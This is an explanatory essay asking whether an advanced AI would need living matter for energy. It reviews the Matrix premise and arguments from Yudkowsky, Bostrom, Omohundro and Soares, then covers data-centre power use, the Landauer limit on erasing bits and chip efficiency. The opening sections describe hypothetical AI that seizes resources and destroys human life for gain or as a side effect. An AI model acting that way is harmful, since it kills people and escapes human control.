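# Would a machine intelligence need living matter for energy? The physics of computing and its energy supply

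## The question and the physics it needs

Computers need energy, and living things store it. In some stories about artificial intelligence (AI), and in some serious warnings about it, a machine intelligence far more capable than people uses human bodies, or everything alive on Earth, as fuel. Much of this idea can be checked with calculations. Physicists can work out the least energy that a step of computing takes, and ecologists have estimated how much living matter there is. Calculation is less helpful for predicting what a machine would choose to do with a source of energy, because that depends on its goals.

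The best-known version is the film *The Matrix* (1999). Its machines once ran on sunlight, people darkened the sky to cut them off, and the machines now keep people in pods and draw power from their bodies. The picture has spread well beyond the film. Caruso (2024), in *How might a misaligned Artificial Superintelligence break up a human being*, asked the readers of an online forum how an AI could use people as an energy source, an idea that Caruso remembered from some writer on AI safety. One reply suggested the Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions by which cells get energy out of food. Another reader traced the question to the film, objected that human "batteries" make very little sense as physics, and pointed out that people who warn of AI catastrophe talk about atoms. (This reader did not think much of the atoms argument either.)

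The line about atoms comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a danger to human survival. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made out of atoms "which it can use for something else". The goals of this AI give life no weight, for or against. The line also refers to matter in general, which has other uses besides fuel. In a later version, which the economist Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, the machine's goal is to make paperclips, and leaving you alive is an opportunity cost, the economists' term for what one gives up by not putting a thing to its best other use. An opportunity cost can be tiny, and a machine can bear one without running short of anything.

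### Three claims

Talk of AI and fuel tends to run three claims together:

1. A machine would need living matter for energy.
2. A machine would not need living matter but would gain by taking it.
3. A machine would destroy life while taking something else, such as land or sunlight.

The three claims call for different evidence. Need (claim 1) is false if another source can supply enough energy, which is why the film has to darken the sky first. Gain (claim 2) holds if living matter yields more energy than the machine spends collecting and converting it, and if the same effort would not have yielded more elsewhere. Destruction as a side effect (claim 3) does not require living things to contain usable energy, just as a new reservoir can drown a wood without anyone using the trees as fuel.

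Writers who take the danger seriously give two kinds of argument, one from what the machine would gain and one from the side effects of its actions. The argument from gain goes back at least to a mailing-list exchange in which Billy Brown doubted that a superintelligence would care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Brown (1999), *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why it wouldn't, since everyone could be dead if the machine were better off with our atoms, "however slightly". Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, unless its designers took special precautions.

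Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closest to the film in a 2023 parable. The book's online supplement reprints it on the page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* The AI in the parable burns every human and the rest of the biosphere (all living matter on Earth) for fuel, and pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun "to fuse more efficiently". Burning the biosphere is claim 2, since an AI that can mine the Sun does not need living matter as fuel. Taking the hydrogen is claim 3, since it would end the sunlight on which nearly all life depends, whether or not the AI burned living things. Soares meant the parable as a point about what an AI might value and gave no figures, so although it is good evidence of what he believes, it is poor evidence of whether burning the biosphere would be worthwhile. None of these writers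 defends claim 1.

### Energy and power, stock and flow

Energy is the capacity to heat or move things. It is measured in joules, and lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy is transferred, measured in joules per second, or watts. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in three minutes uses 360,000 joules. Electricity bills are in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy used by a 1,000-watt device in an hour, or 3.6 million joules, so the kettle uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. National statistics are in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours.

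A tonne of dry firewood is a stock of about 15 billion joules, which its owner can use once. The sunlight on the owner's roof is a flow, which keeps arriving. A stock *E* lasts for a time *t* = *E*/*P* if its owner draws on it at power *P*, so a stove that releases heat at 2,000 watts would burn the tonne in about 87 days. Whether the woodpile or the roof is the bigger source of energy depends on the period. The woodpile may well supply more over one cold week, but the roof will supply more over thirty years. Living matter is a stock that is slowly replenished. A forest takes decades to grow, and after a fire there is only the regrowth to harvest.

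### Temperature, entropy and free energy

Energy never disappears, so an energy shortage is always a shortage of usable energy. Temperature helps explain what makes energy usable. It measures how vigorously a thing's particles jostle, not how much energy the thing holds. A spark from a sparkler can be at more than 1,000 °C but holds too little energy to harm the hand, while a lukewarm bath holds millions of joules. Heat flows by itself only from hot things to cold ones.

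Entropy is a way to measure this one-way flow of heat. When heat *Q* enters a body at absolute temperature *T* (in kelvin, which is Celsius plus 273), the body's entropy rises by *Q*/*T*, and when the heat leaves, its entropy falls by *Q*/*T*. Suppose 1,000 joules leak from boiling water at 373 kelvin into a kitchen at 293. The water loses 1,000/373 = 2.68 joules per kelvin of entropy and the kitchen gains 1,000/293 = 3.41, so the total rises by 0.73. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the heat can't flow back into the water on its own.

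The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy with the formula *S* = *k* ln *W*. Here *S* is the entropy, *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Milk and coffee have vastly more mixed arrangements than separate ones, which is why stirring mixes them but won't separate them again.

Free energy is the part of a store's energy that can become useful work at a given temperature. In the simplest case, with temperature and volume constant, it is *F* = *E* − *TS*, where *TS* is the part that entropy makes unavailable. For heat, the unavailable part can be large. An ideal engine running between the boiling water and the kitchen could have turned 214 of those 1,000 joules into work (the entropy increase times the temperature of the kitchen, 0.73 × 293), but the leak made that work permanently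 unrecoverable. A lukewarm source yields a much smaller share. A 150-litre bath at 40 °C in a bathroom at 20 °C holds about 12.6 million joules more than the same water at room temperature, but a perfect engine could get only about 0.4 million joules of work from it, roughly what two laptop batteries store. The batteries can deliver nearly all their energy as work. A comparison of living matter with sunlight or uranium therefore has to allow for how much of each source's energy a machine can convert.

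### What living matter stores and what a computer takes in

Carbon dioxide and water are what a wood fire leaves behind, along with a little ash. A plant makes fuel out of them again. In photosynthesis it uses sunlight to split water, lets the oxygen go, and joins the hydrogen to carbon dioxide to make sugar:

6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O + light → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

The reverse reaction releases energy because the atoms hold together more tightly in carbon dioxide and water than in sugar and oxygen gas. A gram of glucose releases about 16,000 joules when it reacts with oxygen, and nearly all of that is free energy, whether the glucose burns in a second or a muscle uses it over an hour. Wood, fat and flesh consist largely of other carbon compounds that organisms build from such sugars, and they react with oxygen in the same way. The reaction needs oxygen as much as it needs carbon, so a log on the Moon is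 no use as fuel. It also needs something to start it, such as a match or an enzyme, which is why a forest can stand for centuries in air that could burn it. Apart from some microbes that live on chemicals from rocks, all living things get their energy from the Sun, either directly or by eating something that did.

A computer cannot use sugar directly. It runs on electricity, which is almost pure free energy. A chip holds billions of transistors, tiny switches that open and close as charge moves on and off them, and each movement drives a current through a resistance and warms it. The finished calculation is a pattern of charges or magnetic spots that holds almost none of the energy used to produce it. A server that draws 1,000 watts therefore warms its room as much as a 1,000-watt electric heater would. The heat a machine must pass to its surroundings is called waste heat, and it eventually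 accounts for nearly all the energy the machine uses.

Removing this heat is a large part of the engineering. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the usual method in a modern data centre, a building full of servers. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates, picks up the servers' heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that a single rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator has to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce.

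### How much electricity data centres use now

The agency's full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), has the most widely used figures. It puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Averaged over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is about 55 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), or 48% of the data centres' installed capacity of 114 GW. Computing equipment used 352 of the 485 TWh, and cooling, power supply and lighting used the rest.

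AI accounts for about a third. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives a figure of 155 TWh, from the agency's data, for AI-focused data centres, which have many of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The share is approximate because there is no sharp boundary between these and ordinary data centres.

| | Energy in a year | Average power |
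|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 TWh | 18 GW |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| World electricity generation, 2025 | 31,800 TWh | 3,600 GW |
| World primary energy, 2024 | 177,000 TWh | 20,000 GW |

AI uses between 0.1% and 0.2% of primary energy, which is all the energy people draw from fuels and other sources before conversion. The data company S&P Global puts the electricity use of all data centres about 60% above the agency's figure, but its estimate is still only about 2.5% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the gap between the two figures to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P Global counts.

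Ostrovsky writes that AI was using tens of gigawatts by the middle of 2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW. This is higher than the 2025 average of 18 GW because it is an estimate of what the machines could draw at full load, and it includes chips that came into use after 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the guide, estimates worldwide demand by multiplying the maximum power of the AI chips that companies have sold by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and other overhead.

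The largest data centres now have power capacities comparable to a city's average demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) for its computing equipment alone. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is second with 946 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. The trend is clearer, with the record for a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spencer and Singh project that all data centres together will use roughly 950 TWh in 2030, an average of about 108 GW.

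None of these machines depends on living matter. Ostrovsky estimates that roughly 65% of the energy data centres use in 2026 comes from non-renewable sources, and new gas turbines are pushing that share up. Coal and gas are mostly the remains of organisms that died millions of years ago, so part of today's computing runs on sunlight that living things once stored. But other sources could replace these fuels. For claim 1 to come true, machines' energy use would have to grow until every other source fell short while living matter could still supply enough.

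## The least energy it takes to erase a bit

How much energy machines may one day use depends on how much computing they do and how little energy each step can take. Physicists have worked out a minimum for one kind of step, erasing a bit. A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1, and erasing it means setting it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it was before. Erasure is an irreversible operation, meaning that its input cannot be recovered from its output. The least heat that erasing one bit releases is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who proposed it in 1961.

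### From two wells to one

A particle in a trough with two dips, called wells, can store a bit, with the left well standing for 0 and the right for 1. The surrounding molecules constantly knock the particle about with a typical energy of *kT*, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If crossing the hump between the wells takes many times this energy, the particle may stay in one well for years. If it takes much less, the particle wanders between the wells and cannot reliably store the bit.

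The physicists Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, describe a way to erase such a memory in four steps:

1. Lower the hump below *kT*, so that the particle can wander through both wells.
2. Push the particle slowly to the left, for instance with an electric field if it carries a charge.
3. Raise the hump again.
4. Take the push away, slowly.

The particle ends up in the left well wherever it began, and nobody has to know where that was.

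Boltzmann's formula, *S* = *k* ln *W*, gives the change in entropy. Suppose that each well offers the particle *w* microscopic arrangements. Before the erasure the particle may be in either well, which makes 2*w* arrangements, and afterwards it has only the *w* of the left well. Its entropy changes by

Δ*S* = *k* ln *w* − *k* ln 2*w* = −*k* ln 2

The number *w* drops out, so the size and shape of the wells make no difference as long as the two are alike. By the second law, the surroundings have to gain at least the *k* ln 2 that the particle loses. Heat *Q* brings them *Q*/*T* of entropy, so *Q*/*T* is at least *k* ln 2, and

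*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, would erase about 350 billion billion bits.

A calculation of the work gives the same answer. A particle with the run of both wells is like a gas of one molecule, which presses on its container with an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *V* is the volume. Squeezing it slowly into half the volume takes

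*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

where the integral runs from half the volume to the whole. The temperature stays the same and so does the particle's average energy, which means that all the work leaves as heat.

Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even an ideal refrigerator would use exactly as much energy to pump the heat from 3 kelvin up to 300 as the cold computer saved.

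### Maxwell's demon

The idea that information is related to heat is older than computers. In a letter of 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber warms up and the other cools down, although the being does no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the being a demon, and it is still known as Maxwell's demon.

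Leo Szilard simplified the puzzle in 1929 by reducing the gas to one molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and looks to see which side the molecule is on. It then lets the molecule push the partition, like a piston, into the empty half and lift a weight. The push yields *kT* ln 2 of work, and the molecule replaces the energy it loses with heat from the walls. When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon can start over. Each round turns heat from the surroundings entirely into work, which the second law rules out, so the round must include a hidden increase in entropy of at least *k* ln 2.

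For decades most physicists thought that the energy needed to observe the molecule offset the engine's gain. Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor argued that the demon needs light to see the molecule, and that producing the light takes more energy than the engine yields. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, disagrees. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), he finds Szilard's paper ambiguous on this point. Most of the text attributes the entropy increase to acquiring information, but in the detailed calculation at the end the entropy rises when the apparatus resets.

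Landauer started from the fact that a computer often takes two different logical states to the same next state, as when it erases a bit. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic states, because any motion can in principle run backwards. The difference between the two old states must therefore remain somewhere outside the memory, in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. *Eaters of the lotus* (Norton, 2005) quotes a passage in which Landauer put the minimum at 0.6931 *kT*, or *kT* ln 2, for each bit restored.

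In 1982 Bennett used this to resolve the problem of the demon. Observing the molecule can in principle use no energy, because setting a blank memory to match the molecule's position is reversible. But at the end of the round the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". A demon with a lot of memory can delay erasing these records, but it eventually has to, and erasing each one takes at least the *kT* ln 2 of energy that the engine extracted in that round.

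The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to design a demon that never erases. It runs one short program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each program ends by reversibly resetting the memory. Bennett replied that both programs then return to the same first instruction. The machine could have reached that instruction from either program, so the information about which side the molecule was on is lost, just as it would be with an explicit erase instruction.

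Bennett also distinguished between erasing random bits and erasing calculated ones. Erasing a random bit can move entropy from the bit to its surroundings without creating any. But most bits that a computer discards are not random, because it calculated them from its input. Erasing one of these releases at least as much heat and also creates entropy. Bennett regards this loss as avoidable, because a programmer can rewrite the calculation to do without the erasure.

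### The experiments

Nobody tested the limit for half a century because the heat involved was far too small to measure with a thermometer. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that experimenters eventually learned to track a single particle instead and calculate the work and heat from its path and the forces along it.

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon did this with a glass bead about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in water. A laser beam that jumped rapidly between two points held the bead in a pair of wells. To erase, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the hump between the wells, and then moved the chamber so that the water dragged the bead to one side. They repeated the cycle many times at different speeds, and the slower they went, the closer the average heat came to the Landauer limit. The bead sometimes finished on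 the wrong side because the team couldn't fully control the shape of the wells. Unreliable erasure has a lower minimum because some of the information survives, and a test has to allow for this. If erasure succeeds nine times in ten, the minimum is about 0.37 *kT* instead of 0.69 *kT*.

Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer avoided the problem in 2014 by simulating the double well. A camera tracked a charged particle in water, and electrodes applied the force that a real double well would have exerted at the particle's current position. This let the experimenters choose the shape of the wells, and the particle finished in the correct one practically every time. Extrapolated to very slow erasure, the work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, which agrees with the theoretical minimum of 0.69 *kT*. In a control version, in which the particle could end up in either well, the work fell to almost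 zero.

According to the review, a later test with two unequal wells erased a bit using less than *kT* ln 2 of energy. Erasure takes less energy when the particle ends up in the larger well, because its entropy then falls by less than *k* ln 2. But storing the other value requires extra work to squeeze the particle into the smaller well, so the saving disappears over a full cycle of writing and erasing.

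In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues measured the energy used to erase bits in nanomagnets, which are closer to computer hardware than beads in water are. Nanomagnets are specks of magnetic material that store a bit in the direction of their magnetisation, as a hard disk does. One magnetic field lowered the barrier between the two directions, and another pushed the magnets towards the chosen one. The team tracked the magnetisation by reflecting laser light off the magnets, then calculated how much energy the magnets had lost. They lost about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin, which is about 45% above the limit, but the measurement was uncertain enough to be consistent with the limit itself.

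Physicists have since run tests on quantum systems. Yan, Xiong and Rehan (2018), in *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, used a single trapped ion, an electrically charged atom, to test an exact equation relating the energy used in erasing to the change in entropy of the ion's quantum surroundings. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024), published in *Nature Physics* in 2025, extends the tests to a gas of ultracold atoms. The experimenters treated part of the gas as the system and the rest as its surroundings, changed the conditions suddenly, and tracked the entropy and energy flowing between them. They didn't erase a bit, so they tested the general relation between entropy and energy behind the limit, not the value *kT* ln 2. A comparison from July 2026, *Quantum vs Classical Erasure*, has the subtitle "Equal Bounds but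 Unequal Costs", meaning that the minimum energy is the same for quantum and classical bits but the energy an actual erasure takes is different.

### Erasing quickly

Every one of the bead experiments approached the limit by going slowly. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024), a study of the type of memory that sits inside processors, divides the heat into two parts:

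*Q* = *kT* ln 2 + *T*Δ*S*

Here Δ*S* is the total entropy the erasure creates in the bit and its surroundings. For a random bit, it is zero if the erasure is infinitely slow and positive if it is any faster.

The extra energy depends on speed, as the friction on a bead moving through water illustrates. Water resists the bead with a force proportional to its speed, so dragging it a distance *d* in a time *t* takes a force proportional to *d*/*t* and work proportional to *d*²/*t*. Moving a bead like the one in Lyon a thousandth of a millimetre in one second takes about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, more than six times the Landauer limit. The same movement takes about two thirds of the limit over ten seconds and several thousand times the limit over a thousandth of a second.

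Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, showed that even with the best possible procedure, the extra work for a bit of this kind is still inversely proportional to the time the erasure takes. The extra work also grows with the initial spread of the particle's position, much as it grows with *d*² in the friction estimate. The companion paper, *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), points out that the infinitely slow case never applies to practical systems.

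The extra energy needed depends heavily on the kind of memory. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (Giorgini, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and calculates the whole range of outcomes, since the work can vary from one erasure to the next even when the procedure is identical. Small memories need much less extra energy. If the bead and the distance it moves are both a thousand times smaller, an erasure of the same duration loses a billion times less energy to friction. In 2018 Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits in magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin, both quickly and with close to the minimum energy, because the magnetism of a single molecule can turn very fast.

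A good erasure procedure also reduces wasted energy. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an experiment with three quantum dots, tiny islands on a wire that can each hold an electron. An electron on the first dot stands for 1 and an empty dot for 0. The second dot serves as the surroundings, and the third detects whether the electron is there. To erase the bit, the experimenters raised the energy of the first dot until the electron had almost certainly left. They wasted less energy by varying the rate of this increase than by keeping it steady, which nobody had demonstrated in a quantum dot before.

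A tiny vibrating beam in thin air loses very little energy to friction, and in 2021 Salambô Dago and colleagues used one to erase a bit in a tenth of a second at almost exactly the Landauer limit. Even with so little friction, erasing the bit still faster takes more work, because heat can't leave the memory quickly enough. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) covers the transition from erasure at constant temperature to erasure too fast for heat to escape. In the second case, halving the space the beam can move in doubles its temperature, which raises its average energy from *kT* to 2*kT*. The erasure therefore takes 1 *kT* of work, modestly more than the 0.69 *kT* a slow one takes.

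Erasing a bit may also require a minimum time. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, worked out the best way to erase a bit that consists of one quantum particle in close contact with its surroundings. Their result suggests a minimum of *ħ*/*kT*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At 300 kelvin that is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, roughly ten thousand times shorter than one cycle of a processor's clock. Practical computers erase far more slowly than that but far faster than the bead experiments, and *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) concludes that fast erasure generally takes far more energy than the Landauer limit.

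### Norton's objection

Most physicists accept the limit. But John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh who helped design the demon that never erases, has argued for more than twenty years that the usual proofs assume their conclusion.

Norton objects to the count of 2*w* arrangements. A particle can store a bit only if it stays in one well, so it has only *w* arrangements both before and after the erasure. Norton (2011) argues in *Waiting for Landauer* that erasing need only move the particle, which does not lower its entropy. In his view, the factor of two describes someone's ignorance of which well the particle is in. He argues in *A Hot Mess* that the *W* in Boltzmann's formula counts the states that a particle actually wanders through. In the four-step procedure, the particle does wander through both wells once the hump is down, and Norton agrees that this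 step creates *k* ln 2 of entropy. But he denies that anyone has shown every possible erasure to need such a step.

Jordan and Manikandan reply that relocating the particle takes two routines, one that moves it and one that leaves it alone. Choosing between them requires knowing which well the particle is in, and that knowledge is a second copy of the bit, which still has to be erased. Landauer made much the same argument in 1961. Norton answers, in the same exchange, that this describes how computers usually work but doesn't prove that no device could work differently.

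He and Earman also argued that using erasure to defeat the demon is circular. If one assumes that the demon obeys the second law, it fails by assumption and erasure adds nothing to the argument. Without that assumption, one needs an independent reason to believe that erasing a bit must dissipate energy. Bennett largely concedes this. He calls Landauer's principle in a sense a restatement of the second law, useful because it correctly identifies where the dissipation must occur. His concession weakens erasure as a defence of the second law, but it doesn't change the minimum energy of erasure for anyone who already accepts that law.

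In 2007 James Ladyman and colleagues tried to prove the limit more generally. They argued that if a device could erase a bit with less energy than the limit, coupling it to Szilard's one-molecule gas would turn heat into work repeatedly, so no such device can exist. Norton objected in 2011 that the proof's idealised steps alone would be enough to build a machine that breaks the second law, which would make the proof's assumptions inconsistent. Ladyman and Robertson defended the proof against this objection in *Landauer Defended* (2013).

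The most thorough reply comes from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, does not assume the second law but derives a version of it, one that holds on average, from the mechanics of particles. If one procedure resets both a 0 and a 1, and creates average entropies of *δ*₀ and *δ*₁ in doing so, then

e^(−*δ*₀/*k*) + e^(−*δ*₁/*k*) ≤ 1

If erasing a 0 and erasing a 1 add equal entropy to the surroundings, each must add at least *k* ln 2. A designer can reduce one below that only by raising the other above it. If erasing a 0 adds just 0.1 *k*, erasing a 1 adds at least 2.35 *k*. The proof assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and carry no trace of the bit. Norton had complained in 2005 that such assumptions already contain most of the second law. His complaint is fair as philosophy, but the surroundings of any real computer meet the assumptions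 closely enough.

Norton has since come closer to his critics' view. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) accepts a minimum of *kT* ln 2 for what he calls strong erasure, in which one procedure works for both values and leaves the surroundings in the same state either way. He still rejects deriving this minimum from ignorance of the bit's value. He finds no minimum for weak erasure, which may leave a trace of the old value in the surroundings. The case of practical interest is weak erasure that hides the trace in a slight difference of heating, but he knows of no procedure that would do this.

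Norton now argues mainly that the true minimum is higher than Landauer's limit. At the scale of molecules, random knocks (fluctuations) can reverse a process. By Boltzmann's formula, a process that creates only *k* ln 2 of entropy is just twice as likely to be found finished as back at its start. Odds of twenty to one take 3 *k*, and odds of a billion to one take about 21 *k*, thirty times the entropy in Landauer's limit. Myrvold answers that the limit applies to the average, which includes both the knocks that help and those that hinder, and that an experimenter can bring this average as close to the minimum as desired by changing the wells slowly enough. But Norton argues, in the exchange with Jordan and Manikandan, that the electric field that moves the particle also fluctuates, and that keeping it steady creates entropy.

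The experiments do not show which view is right. They measured the energy that a bead or a magnet lost, but not the far larger amount used by the lasers, cameras and electronics. They show that the work on the memory itself can come very close to *kT* ln 2. The dispute over fluctuations has a limited effect on estimates of machines' energy needs, because Norton's figure is higher than Landauer's and both are tiny. The standard figure would be too pessimistic only if a bit could be erased with less energy than the limit, and nobody has built a device that does this over a full cycle.

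### Erasing and thinking

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to thinking in general. Measuring something, copying a number into blank memory and carrying out a logical step that can be undone have no such minimum energy. Bennett warns against the belief, which he attributes to several eminent physicists, that every elementary act of handling information requires about *kT*. Counting the steps in proving a theorem or planning a journey doesn't give the least energy needed, because the number of erasures depends on how the program is written. How far a machine could avoid erasures is a question about reversible computing, in which every step can run backwards.

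The limit also doesn't determine how much power a machine needs in total. A machine that erases *N* bits a second at 300 kelvin needs at least *N* × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ watts to do so, and physics doesn't set *N*. The world's data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, enough for at most 1.9 × 10³¹ erasures a second at that temperature. Whether that is plenty or far too little depends on the machine's task. The limit is the same whatever the source of the power, so a joule of electricity from burning wood can erase as many bits as a joule from a solar panel.

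## How far chips and brains are from the minimum

No working computer comes close to the Landauer limit. The H100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022 for training and running AI models, is a useful example because NVIDIA publishes both its speed and its power consumption.

### One chip, worked through

An AI model does its work mostly by multiplying and adding, so engineers measure AI chips in floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, for numbers that take up 16 bits each, and its maximum power as 700 watts. The speed carries an asterisk: it applies only when half of one set of numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. For ordinary calculations the University of Tübingen gives half that speed, or about 989 trillion operations a second. Then

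700 watts ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

7.1 × 10⁻¹³ ÷ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸

One operation takes about 250 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit. This comparison is slightly unfair because an operation loses more than one bit. A multiplication takes in two 16-bit numbers and gives out one, so it loses at least 16 bits, and its energy is about 15 million times the minimum for erasing 16 bits. A chip also needs more than one step to multiply. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800 transistors. Divided among them, the energy of one operation is about 50,000 times the Landauer limit per transistor.

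### Where the excess goes

Only about a fifth of the H100's energy goes into arithmetic, by Ho and colleagues' rough figure of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. Moving the numbers takes much of the rest. Sending one bit across a chip uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly as much as the H100's total for a whole operation, and fetching one bit from the main memory uses about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over a hundred times as much energy as the operation that uses it. The chip limits this energy use by using each number many times before fetching another. At top speed, the H100's memory can deliver one new number for every 590 operations, and by the same figures that traffic alone draws about 134 watts.

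Moving a bit takes energy because a wire stores charge. A wire of capacitance *C* (the charge it holds per volt) at voltage *V* stores

*E* = ½*CV*²

and an ordinary chip turns all of this into heat when the wire discharges. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At 0.7 volts, a millimetre of wire stores about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 17 million Landauer limits, to carry a single bit. Making the wire thinner hardly helps, because its capacitance depends mostly on its length and on the insulation around it. Ho and colleagues found no real change in the capacitance per metre between 2007 and 2022. As transistors shrank, the wires came to dominate.

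Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, since the energy falls with the square of the voltage. But transistors never switch off completely, which limits how low the voltage can go. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts to change its current tenfold. In theory a circuit could run on 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the savings. Ho and colleagues regard 0.1 volts as the lowest plausible value for a practical chip. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy about fiftyfold.

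The need to avoid errors also sets a minimum energy for each switch. The chance that random jostling overcomes a barrier of height *E* on one attempt is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. A barrier of 20 *kT* would let through about 300 billion errors a second, while a barrier of 60 *kT* would let through about one every nine days. Since 60 *kT* is only 87 times the Landauer limit, reliability explains a small part of the factor of 50,000 per transistor. Most of the rest comes from engineering that could in principle be improved.

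Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor while it is idle, was once a serious worry. With an older type of transistor, 80 billion of them would waste about 520 watts. Ho and colleagues estimate the loss at about a hundredth of a watt for the design that replaced it, in which the channel stands up like a fin.

Running a chip in a data center takes more power than the chip itself draws. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of the server multiply the power by 1.53, networking by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by another 1.4. Together, these multiply the chip's power by 2.44 at peak load. With this overhead, an H100 operation takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 600 million times the Landauer limit.

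### How much conventional chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, when the H100 was close to the best available, and asked how far its successors could go without a change of principle. They added two terms, the energy of switching the transistors and the energy of charging the wires:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the heat from one switch, *N* is the number of switches per operation (with one wire charged per switch), *c* is the wire's capacitance per metre and *L* is its average length. The estimate comes from repeatedly drawing random values for each quantity from a chosen range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

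To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, because a multiplier for numbers four times as long needs roughly sixteen times the circuitry. That leaves 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times better than the H100. They gave even odds that progress would stop before that point. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times. At their central estimate, one operation would still take 1.2 million times the Landauer limit. They left out chips that recover the charge from their wires, compute with light, or merge memory and processor.

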